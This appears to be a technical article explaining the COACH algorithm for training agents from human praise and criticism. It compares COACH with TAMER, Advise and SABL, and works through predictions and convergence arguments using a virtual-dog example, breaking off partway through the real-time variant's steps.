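# Human feedback as a policy-dependent advantage signal: the COACH algorithm and its evidence

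## Training an agent with praise and criticism

Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH) is an algorithm for training a robot or software agent through praise and criticism. A human trainer watches the agent act and gives positive or negative feedback, and the agent changes its behaviour as the feedback comes in. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) introduced the algorithm in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Most earlier methods assumed that a trainer judges an action only by the behaviour the trainer wants. COACH instead assumes that the trainer compares the action with what the agent currently tends to do, so the same action can earn praise early in training and criticism later.

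A virtual dog is learning to reach its bowl by the shortest path that avoids a garden's flowerbed. Today it avoids the flowerbed but takes too wide a detour. If it walked through the flowers yesterday, the detour is an improvement and the trainer might reasonably praise it, but if it took the shortest correct path yesterday, the same detour is a step backward. A trainer who judges only whether the dog did the right thing would give the same feedback in both cases. The learning algorithm has to turn that feedback into a change in behaviour, and a sensible change depends on which kind of trainer gave it.

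### States, policies and the advantage

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Its standard model is the Markov decision process. At each moment the environment is in some state s (here, the square the dog stands on). The agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′|s,a) and pays out a reward R(s,a,s′). The agent's policy, π(s,a), is the probability that it picks action a in state s. In every state these probabilities add up to one:

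Σₐ π(s,a) = 1

The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, but later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is three steps away is worth 7.29 now. If the only reward is at the bowl, discounting alone makes the dog prefer a short route, because each extra step reduces the reward's present value.

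The action value Q(s,a) is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and then follows its policy. It adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of wherever the agent lands, averaged over the possible next states:

Q(s,a) = Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

The state value V(s) is what the agent can expect from state s if it simply behaves as usual, which makes it the policy's own average of the action values:

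V(s) = Σₐ π(s,a) Q(s,a)

Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage, the quantity at the centre of COACH:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means the action is better than the agent's usual behaviour in that state, and a negative one means it is worse. All three quantities are defined for a particular policy. As the dog gets better at the task, V rises, and a step that used to be better than usual may no longer be, even though the garden hasn't changed.

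Many reinforcement-learning algorithms split the learner into an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, with adjustable parameters. The critic estimates V and, after each step, works out how much better or worse things went than it had expected. This is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The actor makes the action more likely in future if δ is positive and less likely if it is negative. When the critic's values are accurate, δ equals the advantage on average. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that if a person's feedback already behaves like an advantage, the learner can use it in place of the critic.

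Whether feedback does behave like that is an empirical question, and researchers had given other answers before 2017.

### Feedback as a reward

The most direct approach is to use the trainer's signal as the reward in a standard algorithm. Charles Isbell and colleagues did this in 2001 with Cobot, a software agent in an online chat world that learned from many users at once. In 2011, Patrick Pilarski and colleagues trained the controller of a prosthetic arm this way, counting approval as +0.5, disapproval as −0.5 and silence as 0. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, a 2021 survey, reports that the arm controller learned useful policies from consistent feedback and worse ones when the feedback became inconsistent.

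That weakness matters here because the feedback of a trainer who judges against the learner's current behaviour will seem inconsistent if the algorithm assumes a fixed reward. A second difficulty is that an agent that maximises total reward will exploit overly generous feedback, for instance by walking in a loop that earns net praise each time around (a positive reward cycle).

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, kept the numerical signal but no longer had the agent maximize its long-term sum. Their framework, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), treats the trainer's feedback as an unknown function H(s,a) and learns to predict it. At each time step, the program subtracts its prediction from any feedback received since the last step and uses the difference to correct the predictor. If there was no feedback, it skips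 the correction, since the trainer may have looked away or may have stopped because the agent is already good enough. It then predicts the feedback for every action available in the new state and takes the action with the highest prediction.

With an ordinary reward, picking the action with the best immediate prediction would be short-sighted. A dog rewarded only at its bowl gets nothing for a good first step, and a learning algorithm in the same situation has to work out afterwards which earlier steps deserve credit. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer who praises the first step has already considered where it leads, so the feedback includes the long-term consequences. On this view, adding up predicted future feedback would be needless computation. MacGlashan and colleagues similarly suggest that the feedback TAMER learns from can be thought of as examples of Q*, the action value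 under the best policy, for which the greedy choice is the right one.

The predictor only has to rank the actions in each state as the trainer would, even if its numbers are wrong. Knox and Stone also found no need to build in random exploration for the tasks they tried. A trainer who keeps criticising a bad action eventually pushes the prediction for that action below that of some alternative, and the agent tries the alternative. In their two test domains, people without programming expertise trained agents to a good policy in fewer episodes than effective autonomous learners needed.

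They also suspected that trainers expect more for the same praise as the agent improves, which would make H change over time. They had not tested this, but they recommended learning methods that can follow a changing function. Such methods still don't account for why the praise changed. If praise for a mastered step shrinks because the dog now takes that step every time, a predictor that tracks the praise will rate the step lower.

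### Feedback as a label

A different line of work dropped the numbers altogether. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues argued in *Policy Shaping*, a 2013 paper, that nobody knows how much reward "yes, that's right" is worth, and that past attempts to pick a figure had been ad hoc. They treated each piece of feedback as a label, "right" or "wrong", on whether the action was the optimal one. Their algorithm, Advise, allows for mistakes by assuming that a label is correct with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels an action has received in a state minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is optimal is

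C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, one "right" raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.8. If "right" leads "wrong" by two, the estimate is 0.94, and if it leads by three, 0.985. One "right" and one "wrong" cancel, which returns the estimate to 0.5. Griffith and colleagues also assume that the trainer has only one optimal action in mind per state, so evidence for one action counts against the others.

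Advise runs alongside a learner that collects ordinary rewards from the environment, and it combines the two sources by multiplying the probabilities they give each action. Suppose the dog's own experience gives left a probability of 0.6 and right 0.4, while the trainer's labels give left 0.2 and right 0.8. The products are 0.12 for left and 0.32 for right, which rescale to 0.27 and 0.73. The more certain source determines which action is preferred, and no one has to choose how much praise counts relative to reward.

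Griffith and colleagues tested Advise in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. With an error-free label after every action, it scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, where zero is the score of the same learner without feedback. The best rival methods, which converted labels to numbers, scored 0.58 and 0.16. When only half the actions were labeled and one label in five was wrong, Advise still scored highest in Frogger, but one of those rivals beat it in Pac-Man, 0.25 to 0.13. The teacher was a program with a list of the optimal actions, so it could not give a poor learner more credit than a good one for the same action. The results show how Advise performs with such labels, but not whether people give them.

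Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, studied how people use silence when they train an agent. Dog trainers often reward good behaviour and do nothing about bad behaviour, so the lack of a treat also carries information. Their model, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), assumes that the trainer has a target policy and misjudges an action with probability ε. The trainer stays silent with probability μ⁺ after an action they consider correct, and with probability μ⁻ after one they consider incorrect. If a trainer errs 5% of the time and mostly just rewards, with μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9, they will be silent after 14% of correct actions and 86% of incorrect ones, so silence is strong evidence of a mistake. For each state, SABL keeps a probability that each action is the target. It multiplies these probabilities by the likelihood of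 the trainer's latest response, including silence, then rescales them and takes the most probable action.

SABL needs to know the trainer's habits beforehand. A second version, I-SABL, infers them from states where explicit feedback has already settled the correct action. Its rule for choosing among actions comes down to a score:

α × (praise − criticism) + β × silences

Here α is positive, and β is positive or negative according to whether this trainer's silence seems to go with correct or incorrect actions.

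People differ in how they use reward, punishment and silence. In the first two studies, whose volunteers came partly from online dog-training communities, 125 of 227 training sessions were mainly reward and silence, 93 used both reward and punishment, and only 6 were mainly punishment. Among paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 446 of 519 sessions in three studies used both reward and punishment. An algorithm with one fixed interpretation of silence would have worked badly for one of these groups.

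The example of the dog's detour shows a limitation shared by both label methods, SABL and Advise. As Loftin and colleagues explain, their model can treat one action as more likely than another to be correct, but never as more correct. Taking the detour is better than trampling the flowers, but neither is the target behaviour, so both methods treat a trainer's praise for the detour as an error. Loftin and colleagues noted that trainers may change strategy in response to the agent's behaviour, but their equations have no term for this.

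### Feedback relative to the current policy

Six of the eight people who wrote the COACH paper had also worked on that SABL paper, and they name TAMER as a primary inspiration. In 2017 they were therefore rejecting their own earlier assumption as much as anyone else's. MacGlashan and colleagues call feedback policy-independent if it depends only on the state, the action and the behaviour the trainer is teaching, and policy-dependent if it also depends on how the learner currently behaves. Under the policy-dependent reading, the trainer's signal is an estimate of the advantage. Praise for the detour means "better than what you usually do", and the trainer may criticize the same detour once the dog usually does better.

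The COACH paper finds support for policy-dependent feedback in animal training, where textbooks teach people to reduce praise as a behaviour takes hold and to match its size to the improvement. They also recommend successive approximation, in which the trainer praises a rough attempt while it is an improvement and criticises it later. (The COACH paper calls this "policy shaping", a name Griffith and colleagues use for an unrelated method.) The idea was already in the TAMER paper, where Knox and Stone follow B. F. Skinner's tradition in defining shaping as the reinforcement of successively better approximations to a target. A trainer who works that way cannot keep giving the same action the same score.

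Interpreting feedback as an advantage also changes the meaning of a trainer's silence. Pilarski's arm controller treated silence as a reward of zero, TAMER treated it as missing data, and SABL treated it as evidence about whether the action was correct. In COACH, zero feedback leaves the policy unchanged, which is appropriate if the trainer means that the action was about as good as usual.

Later researchers have largely kept this division of the field. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, put Advise under policy shaping, TAMER under reward shaping, and COACH under its own heading, policy-dependent feedback. They cautioned that the kind of feedback people give may vary with the task and the trainer, and that instructions can alter it. If so, no single reading will be correct everywhere. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021),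 in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, analysed COACH mathematically under the same three readings of feedback, as reward, policy or advantage.

Welte and Rayyes (2025), in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, distinguish corrective feedback, in which a person shows or indicates how to change an action, from evaluative feedback, in which the person only judges how well the agent did. They classify COACH and TAMER as evaluative, an approach that requires less expertise from the trainer but leaves the agent more to discover for itself. A different algorithm, Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans, is also abbreviated COACH, and *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) mistakenly gives that full name to the method of MacGlashan and colleagues.

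*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) classifies TAMER as reward replacement, because the agent maximises predicted human feedback instead of a task reward. It classifies COACH and Policy Shaping as "reward-adjacent guidance", which acts on the policy or its updates and leaves the reward unchanged. Of these methods, Bahrpeyma credits only COACH with a formal guarantee, a local convergence result that holds under COACH's own interpretation of feedback. Bahrpeyma also writes that MacGlashan and colleagues showed human feedback to be policy-dependent. Their direct evidence was one online experiment, in which people trained a virtual dog whose every move the researchers had scripted.

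## What the advantage model predicts about feedback

If people's feedback estimates the advantage, it should change in particular ways as a learner improves. Animal trainers would recognise some of these changes. Others are surprising, which makes them better tests of the model. One small example is enough to work them all out.

At a fork in the garden, the virtual dog can walk through the flowers, take the long detour, or take the shortest path that avoids the flowerbed. Suppose these actions have Q-values of 0, 4 and 10, respectively. The table shows three stages of the dog's training, from a novice that tramples the flowers nine times out of ten to an expert that almost always takes the short path.

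| | Novice | Intermediate | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of flowers / detour / short path | 0.90 / 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.05 / 0.15 / 0.80 | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.98 |
| State value V | 0.52 | 8.60 | 9.84 |
| Advantage of the flowers | −0.52 | −8.60 | −9.84 |
| Advantage of the detour | 3.48 | −4.60 | −5.84 |
| Advantage of the short path | 9.48 | 1.40 | 0.16 |
| Average feedback | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average size of feedback, ignoring its sign | 0.94 | 2.24 | 0.31 |

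The novice's V is 0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 4 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.52, so the detour has an advantage of 4 − 0.52 = 3.48. The averages in the last two rows weight each action by how often the dog takes it.

Keeping Q fixed while the policy changes is a simplification, since Q normally shifts as the dog learns. In an early version of their paper, MacGlashan and colleagues make a similar three-action argument but avoid this simplification by assuming that the agent already behaves optimally everywhere else and that every action leads out of the state in question. Under these assumptions, only the choice at the fork still changes.

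Under that assumption, learning changes only V, which is subtracted equally from the values of all three actions. The short path therefore scores 6 more than the detour and 10 more than the flowers, whatever the dog's habits. Between the novice and intermediate stages V rises by 8.08, so praise for the short path shrinks by 8.08 and criticism of the flowers grows by the same amount. A trainer who began to praise less but did not criticize mistakes more would not fit the model.

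### Three strategies from animal training

The advantage reproduces each of the three strategies that MacGlashan and colleagues take from behaviour analysis, the branch of psychology behind much animal training.

Differential feedback, in which the size of the response matches the size of the change, follows from the definition of advantage. A novice that happens to take the short path receives 9.48, compared with 3.48 for the detour. A trainer who gives feedback this way shows the learner which changes matter most, and MacGlashan and colleagues add that the size of the feedback can convey urgency.

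Diminishing returns appear in the praise for the short path, which falls from 9.48 to 1.40 and then to 0.16. A rearranged formula shows why. If Q̄ is the average value of what the dog does when it does something other than a, then

A(s,a) = (1 − π(s,a)) × (Q(s,a) − Q̄)

The first factor is the chance that the dog would have done something else. For the expert on the short path, this chance is 0.02 and the alternatives are worth 2 on average, so the advantage is 0.02 × (10 − 2) = 0.16. The praise shrinks toward zero as this chance does. MacGlashan and colleagues see this as a practical benefit, because the trainer has less and less to do and nobody has to declare that training has ended and the agent is in use.

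However, the model predicts smaller praise, whereas people often use "diminishing returns" to mean less frequent praise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which extends COACH to neural networks, describes a trainer who becomes less likely to praise good behaviour at all. Behaviour analysts also make rewards less frequent, a practice they call schedule thinning. In the classroom game in *The Effect of Schedule Thinning on Student Behavior*, pupils could earn points every two minutes at first, then every three, four and five.

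In the example, praise becomes more frequent, from 10% of the novice's choices to 98% of the expert's, while each instance of praise gets smaller. The model predicts rarer praise only with a further assumption, such as a trainer who doesn't respond when the advantage is smaller than 1 in either direction. This trainer would respond to 10% of the novice's choices, all of the intermediate dog's and 2% of the expert's, and the expert would hear only criticism. An experiment that counts button presses therefore tests both the advantage model and an assumption about how much effort people will make.

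The feedback for the detour shows successive approximation. It is 3.48 from the novice's trainer, −4.60 at the intermediate stage and −5.84 from the expert's trainer, and its sign changes when V passes 4, the detour's own value. MacGlashan and colleagues argue for this change by considering two extremes. If the agent nearly always takes the worst action, the detour, as the middle action, has an advantage close to 4 − 0 = 4, and if the agent nearly always takes the best action, the detour's advantage is close to 4 − 10 = −6. V changes smoothly between these extremes, so praise has to turn into criticism at some point.

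This prediction goes further than ordinary shaping. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* describes how zoos use shaping to get antelopes to enter crates and grizzly bears to give blood samples. The trainer rewards closer and closer approximations, and the classic way to move on from an old one is to stop rewarding it. When B. F. Skinner taught pigeons to peck a spot, he first fed them for turning towards it, then withheld the food until they moved closer, but he did not punish them for merely turning. The advantage model predicts that the trainer will criticize the outgrown detour. A trainer who gives no feedback supplies a zero where the model predicts −4.60. COACH would learn nothing from that zero, though praise for the short path would still make the detour less likely.

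### Zero on average

One might expect a bad learner to receive negative feedback overall and a good one positive feedback. If feedback equals the advantage, its average over the learner's own actions is exactly zero at every stage:

Σₐ π(s,a) A(s,a) = Σₐ π(s,a) Q(s,a) − V(s) = V(s) − V(s) = 0

Shah and colleagues use this identity in their convergence proof. For the intermediate dog, praise adds 0.80 × 1.40 = 1.12, and criticism subtracts 0.05 × 8.60 + 0.15 × 4.60 = 1.12. The novice is criticized nine times out of ten, but the criticism is mild, and the occasional praise is large enough to cancel it.

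Testing this requires feedback that varies in magnitude. In the system that Arumugam and colleagues built, the trainer's signal is −1, 0 or 1, which gives only the direction of the change. A trainer who reported only the sign of each advantage would average −0.80 with the novice, 0.60 with the intermediate dog and 0.96 with the expert. With such feedback, even a trainer who followed the advantage model perfectly would appear to be simply punishing bad dogs and rewarding good ones.

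Advantage feedback also rules out positive reward cycles in a task like this one. When the dog walks in a loop, each step's advantage includes the change in V from one square to the next. Around a full loop these changes cancel except for a small loss to discounting, leaving only the task's own reward for the loop. In the garden that reward is zero, so the loop cannot receive net praise, provided that V is never negative and the policy stays the same along the way. However, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, found that most participants in both of their dog-training experiments gave net praise for such a loop.

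### Habitual mistakes

The model predicts feedback of −0.52 when the novice makes its usual mistake of walking through the flowers. When the expert makes the same mistake, the predicted feedback is −9.84, about nineteen times as large. If the dog trampled the flowers on every walk, the predicted feedback would be zero, because the factor 1 − π(s,a) would be zero.

The advantage model's least intuitive prediction is that trainers criticize a habitual error less than a rare one. An owner whose dog ruins the flowerbed every day would say nothing, but would scold a well-trained dog that did it once. Under the other models of feedback, the criticism would not depend on the dog's habits. A trainer who labels actions right or wrong would call ruining the flowerbed wrong every time, and one who scores actions by a fixed standard would give it the same low score every time. To distinguish these trainers,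 a researcher could let a learner repeat the same error without improving and see whether the criticism stays mild.

Half of the novice dog's feedback, measured by size, comes on the one walk in ten when it does something unusual. If a badly behaved dog never varied its behaviour, an advantage trainer would have nothing to respond to, and the dog would not improve.

The same effect makes the average size of the feedback rise from 0.94 to 2.24 before it falls to 0.31. The size depends on how inconsistent the dog is, so it is small whether the dog is consistently bad or consistently good. With these three actions, the maximum is 5, which occurs when the dog splits its walks evenly between the flowers and the short path.

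The rise occurs only if the learner starts with a bad habit. If the dog began by choosing among the three actions with equal probability, the average size of the feedback would start at 3.56 and fall to 2.24 by the intermediate stage. Many learning programs start by choosing at random, and for them the model predicts a steady decline. A decline is weak evidence for the model, though, because trainers may simply get tired, as MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge. Fatigue would not explain feedback that grew as the learner started to lose a bad habit.

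### What the trainer compares the action with

All these numbers hold only if the trainer compares each action with the learner's actual policy, but someone watching the dog can't see its action probabilities. MacGlashan and colleagues write that a trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner to give exact advantage feedback, and that in practice people estimate the policy from what the learner does. They don't say how people form this estimate or how accurate it is.

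Later papers describe the comparison differently. Shah and colleagues describe it as improvement over the agent's recent decisions, and Arumugam and colleagues as a judgement of recent behaviour relative to the policy the trainer wants. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) says that the sign of the advantage depends on how the current policy relates to earlier ones. This is mathematically wrong, because the formula contains only the dog's current policy, but it could well be right about trainers' psychology. The table compares four possibilities, with the numbers for the novice, intermediate and expert dog in that order.

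| What the trainer compares with | Feedback for the detour | Average feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The dog's current policy | 3.48 / −4.60 / −5.84 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| An impression that falls one stage behind | 3.48 / 3.48 / −4.60 | 0 / 8.08 / 1.24 |
| The dog's last walk, if it was typical | 4 / −6 / −6 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| The best policy | −6 / −6 / −6 | −9.48 / −1.40 / −0.16 |

The current policy determines Q as well as V, so the trainer must also account for what the dog will do after it chooses a route. Suppose the dog can't yet follow the short path to the end and always wanders off it into the flowers, so that choosing it is worth only 2. If the dog takes the detour on 90% of its walks and each of the other routes on 5%, V is 3.70 and the short path has an advantage of −1.70. A strict advantage trainer would criticise the correct turn because this dog won't stay on the path. A trainer who thought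 about where the path could lead would value the turn at 10, which raises V to 4.10, and give it 5.90. The three-action example doesn't show this difference because it assumes that the dog behaves perfectly after the fork.

**The trainer's impression.** People's general impressions of a learner can be accurate. In the second experiment by Ho and colleagues, 37 people each trained a virtual dog over eight game days. The dog's moves were scripted. It chose at random all of the time on the first two days, 45% of the time on the next two, and 10% of the time on the two after that, and it made no errors on the last two. After each day the participants rated the dog's ability, and these ratings correlated with the script at 0.93 on average. Since the dog never got worse, any rating that drifted upwards would have correlated fairly well. The participants also rated how much the dog had improved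 since the day before, which is a harder test because the improvement came in uneven jumps. Those ratings correlated with the script at 0.85.

A trainer can know that a dog is improving without knowing how likely it is to take each path at a given fork. The novice takes the short path on 2% of its walks, so someone who watched 20 walks would have a one-in-three chance of seeing it do so. Arumugam and colleagues deliberately make these probabilities harder to observe by having their agent always take its most probable action, because a random mixture is hard for a trainer to judge. An intermediate dog that behaved this way would look perfect, and a trainer who thought it was perfect would have no reason to praise the short path.

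If the trainer still thinks of the intermediate dog as a novice, the feedback for every action is 8.08 too high. The detour receives praise when it should receive criticism, and average feedback is well above zero, but the order of the three actions does not change. A trainer who is slow to notice progress will therefore seem generous while the learner is improving fast.

A trainer might remember only the last walk and judge the next one against it. The detour then earns 4 if the dog walked through the flowers last time and −6 if it took the short path. While the policy holds steady, this feedback also averages zero, and a habitual mistake usually earns nothing, so neither prediction distinguishes a trainer who remembers only the last walk from one who knows the policy. Feedback after an uncharacteristic lapse would distinguish them. Suppose the expert dog tramples the flowers once and takes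 the detour on its next walk. A trainer who compares the detour with the last walk will give 4, while one who knows the dog will give −5.84.

A trainer's standard can also rise because of what other learners do. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. They used only models whose versions were fixed. For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024, and it rose among both returning and new voters. During 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change.

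The models had not changed, so a comparison with their own policies can't explain the harsher verdicts. Chen and colleagues attribute them to a standard that rises with progress across the whole field, though they allow that voters may instead have become better at spotting flaws. The voters weren't training the models, so it is uncertain how far the finding applies to trainers. But someone who has just seen a neighbour's dog do the same task perfectly may well think less of their own dog's detour, even if their dog has never done better.

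*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies a model in which people choose between two examples of behaviour by comparing each with the best policy. The optimal advantage, Q* − V*, is the action value minus the state value when both assume the best policy, so it measures how much worse an action is than behaving perfectly. At the fork V* is 10, so the flowers score −10, the detour −6 and the short path 0, whatever the dog has been doing.

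The highest score in any state is 0 by definition, so a trainer who used this standard would never praise anything and would criticise habitual mistakes in full every time. Total feedback would still fade as the dog improved, from 9.48 to 1.40 to 0.16, because there would be fewer mistakes to criticise. Fading feedback is therefore not evidence that people judge against the learner's current policy.

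The advantage model predicts that a trainer's feedback on the same action should change in a known direction when the learner's previous behaviour is different. Praise for the detour is not decisive evidence for the model, because a trainer could judge by the best policy and add a fixed 7 points of encouragement to everything, which would give the detour 1 point at every stage. Inconsistent feedback isn't enough either, since careless feedback is also inconsistent. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), which collected real-time feedback from 50 evaluators, found very different ratings for near-identical behaviour at different moments.

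## How COACH learns, and what is proved about it

In its basic form, COACH stores only a policy, with no model of the trainer or estimate of V, and each piece of feedback changes the policy directly. The update rule comes from a theorem about ordinary rewards.

### From the policy gradient to the update

The policy's parameters, θ, are the adjustable numbers that determine how likely each action is, and ρ is the discounted reward the agent can expect from the start of the task. The gradient ∇ρ lists how fast ρ rises or falls as each parameter increases. By repeatedly changing the parameters in small steps along the gradient, the agent moves towards a policy that no small change can improve.

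Computing the gradient looks hard, because a change in policy alters both what the agent does in each state and which states it reaches. In 1999 Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that it has a simple form:

∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s,a) Q(s,a)

Here d(s) is a discounted count of visits to state s, where a visit after t steps counts as γᵗ. The formula has no term for how d changes with the policy, so an agent can estimate the gradient from the states it visits.

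The inner sum runs over all actions, but the agent takes only one at a time and takes its favourites more often. Dividing by π(s,a) corrects for that. The update after a single action is then

Δθ = α × [∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)] × f

where α is the learning rate and f is an estimate of Q(s,a). In an actor-critic program f comes from the critic. In COACH it is the trainer's feedback.

We can check that this works by averaging the update over the actions the agent might take in state s. Each action's term is weighted by its probability π(s,a), which cancels the division and leaves Σₐ ∇π(s,a) f(s,a). If f equals Q on average, this expression equals the inner sum in the theorem.

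If the trainer subtracts a number v(s) that depends on the state but not on the action, the average update stays the same. The subtraction adds the term −v(s) Σₐ ∇π(s,a), and the sum is zero because the action probabilities in each state always add up to one. The advantage is the special case in which v(s) = V(s).

### One step of a softmax policy

In the simplest kind of policy each action has a numerical preference in each state, and a softmax formula turns the preferences into probabilities:

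π(s,a) = exp θ(s,a) / Σ_b exp θ(s,b)

For this policy, the ratio in square brackets is easy to compute. After the agent takes action a, COACH adds αf(1 − π(s,a)) to the preference for a and subtracts αf π(s,b) from the preference for every other action b.

With three equally likely actions, feedback of +1 and a learning rate of 0.3, COACH raises the preference for the chosen action by 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2 and lowers the other two by 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1 each. If all three preferences started at zero, the chosen action's probability rises from 0.333 to e^0.2 / (e^0.2 + 2e^−0.1) = 0.403.

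If the agent already takes the action 98% of the time, the same praise raises its preference by only 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006. The update itself therefore has diminishing returns, in addition to any in the trainer's feedback. An advantage trainer would give the expert dog 0.16 for the short path, which raises the preference by about 0.001, but a trainer who kept giving 1 would do little harm here. Criticism of a rare lapse has a much larger effect. If the expert tramples the flowers, feedback of −1 lowers that preference by 0.297 and cuts the probability of trampling from 1% to 0.56%.

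*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives the change in a preference, averaged over the agent's choices, as proportional to the product of the discounted frequency of the state, the probability of the action and the action's advantage. At the fork in the garden, the Q-values are 0 for the flowers, 4 for the detour and 10 for the short path. For the short path, the product of the last two factors is 0.02 × 9.48 = 0.19 for the novice dog, 0.80 × 1.40 = 1.12 for the intermediate dog and 0.98 × 0.16 = 0.16 for the expert. The novice, which has a strong bad habit, therefore learns about as slowly as the expert, which has almost nothing left to learn.

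Offsets change what happens on a single walk, but not these averages. The table shows how much the preference for the short path moves, before multiplying by the learning rate, if the three routes are equally likely.

| Trainer's feedback | Dog took the flowers | Dog took the detour | Dog took the short path | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 0 | −1.33 | 6.67 | 1.78 |
| Advantage | 1.56 | 0.22 | 3.56 | 1.78 |
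| Q − 100 | 33.33 | 32.00 | −60.00 | 1.78 |

The trainer in the last row criticises everything, so each correct choice makes the dog less likely to repeat it. The average update still favours the short path, but only because the trainer criticises the other routes more harshly. With a learning rate small enough to average over many walks, this dog would learn the short path, but training would take longer than a person would tolerate. Sutton and colleagues recommend using the best available estimate of V as the offset because the choice can greatly affect the variance. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh use the same softmax update for a problem with a single state, and subtract the average reward so far.

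### What the trainer has to get right

MacGlashan and colleagues claim that COACH converges to a local optimum of the expected discounted reward under three conditions. The agent must visit states in the proportions d(s), it must draw its actions from its own policy, and the feedback for an action must equal, on average, Q(s,a) minus a number that depends only on the state. They name two kinds of feedback that meet the third condition, Q itself and the advantage, both computed for the learner's current policy.

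MacGlashan and colleagues offer no separate proof, since the result follows from the policy gradient theorem. The convergence theorem of Sutton and colleagues also requires bounded rewards, a sufficiently smooth policy, and a learning rate that shrinks towards zero slowly enough that the steps still add up to infinity. It uses exact average updates, so learning from single actions needs an extra assumption about noise. Under these conditions the gradient converges to zero, which can happen at a local optimum or at a saddle point, where some small changes to the policy would still improve it. In their simulations, MacGlashan and colleagues kept COACH's learning rate fixed at 0.05, which is normal practice but not covered by the theorem.

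How much it matters that convergence is only local depends on how the agent stores its policy. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that if every action in every state has its own preference, the softmax gradient eventually leads to the best policy overall. According to *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, the shortfall in value after t updates shrinks in proportion to 1/t. But the constant in this rate can be enormous. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) reports that on some tasks the method needs exponentially many updates to make any real progress, roughly because the best action's probability gets close to zero. When states share parameters, as in a neural network, there may be exponentially many inferior local maxima in the worst case, according to *Ordering-based Conditions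 for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025).

The human trainer has to satisfy the condition on the feedback but can only estimate the learner's policy. Not every error in the estimate matters. One trainer might have an outdated impression of the dog, another might judge it against its last walk, and a third might judge it against the best policy. Each trainer's feedback differs from the exact advantage by an offset that does not depend on the route the dog has just chosen. At this fork, all three therefore produce the same average update as a trainer who knows the dog's probabilities exactly.

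So the trainer does not need to know how the dog usually behaves at the fork, which is surprising for an algorithm built around comparing actions with that behavior. The outcome depends on how the trainer ranks the routes and how far apart the trainer places their values. A trainer who likes the detour and overrates it by 7 will value it at 11, more than the short path, and COACH will teach the dog to take the detour.

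Standards that drift during a session are mostly harmless for the same reason, if they drift equally for every action. *Pref-GUIDE* removes most of the drift differently, by turning ratings into comparisons between pieces of behaviour that occurred close together in time. A slow drift affects the ratings of both pieces similarly, so it largely cancels.

The trainer does have to know what the dog will do after the fork. The dog that always wanders off the short path into the flowers takes that path on only 5% of its walks. A trainer who gives the exact advantage scores the correct turn −1.70, which pushes the dog's preference for that turn by an average of 0.05 × −1.70 = −0.085. A trainer who scores the turn by where the path could lead gives 5.90, which pushes the preference up by an average of 0.295.

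The convergence result covers only the first of these trainers, yet that trainer steers the dog away from the short path, which gives the dog fewer chances to learn the end of it. There is also a good argument for the second trainer's method if the policy has separate action preferences for each state. Values that assume the best future behaviour never change, so each state is a separate choice among actions with fixed scores, and the basic update moves the policy towards the action with the highest score. The proof that COACH converges with advantage feedback is therefore not a reason to think that people give such feedback, or that they would teach better if they did.

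### Real-time COACH

The update assumes one piece of feedback per action, delivered at once. A robot that chooses an action every 33 milliseconds has taken several more by the time anyone can press a button. Real-time COACH, the version MacGlashan and colleagues designed for this situation, needs a starting policy, a learning rate, a delay of d steps and a set of decay rates λ. Each decay rate has its own eligibility trace e, a fading running sum of the ratio ∇π/π for past actions. All traces start at zero, and at every step t the program does the following:

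1. It draws an action from the current policy, carries it out and observes the next state.
2. It adds up the feedback that has arrived to get f, and records which trace the trainer has selected.
3. It updates every trace with the action from d steps ago: e ← λe + ∇π(s₍t−d₎, a₍t−d₎) / π(s₍t−d₎, a₍t−d₎).
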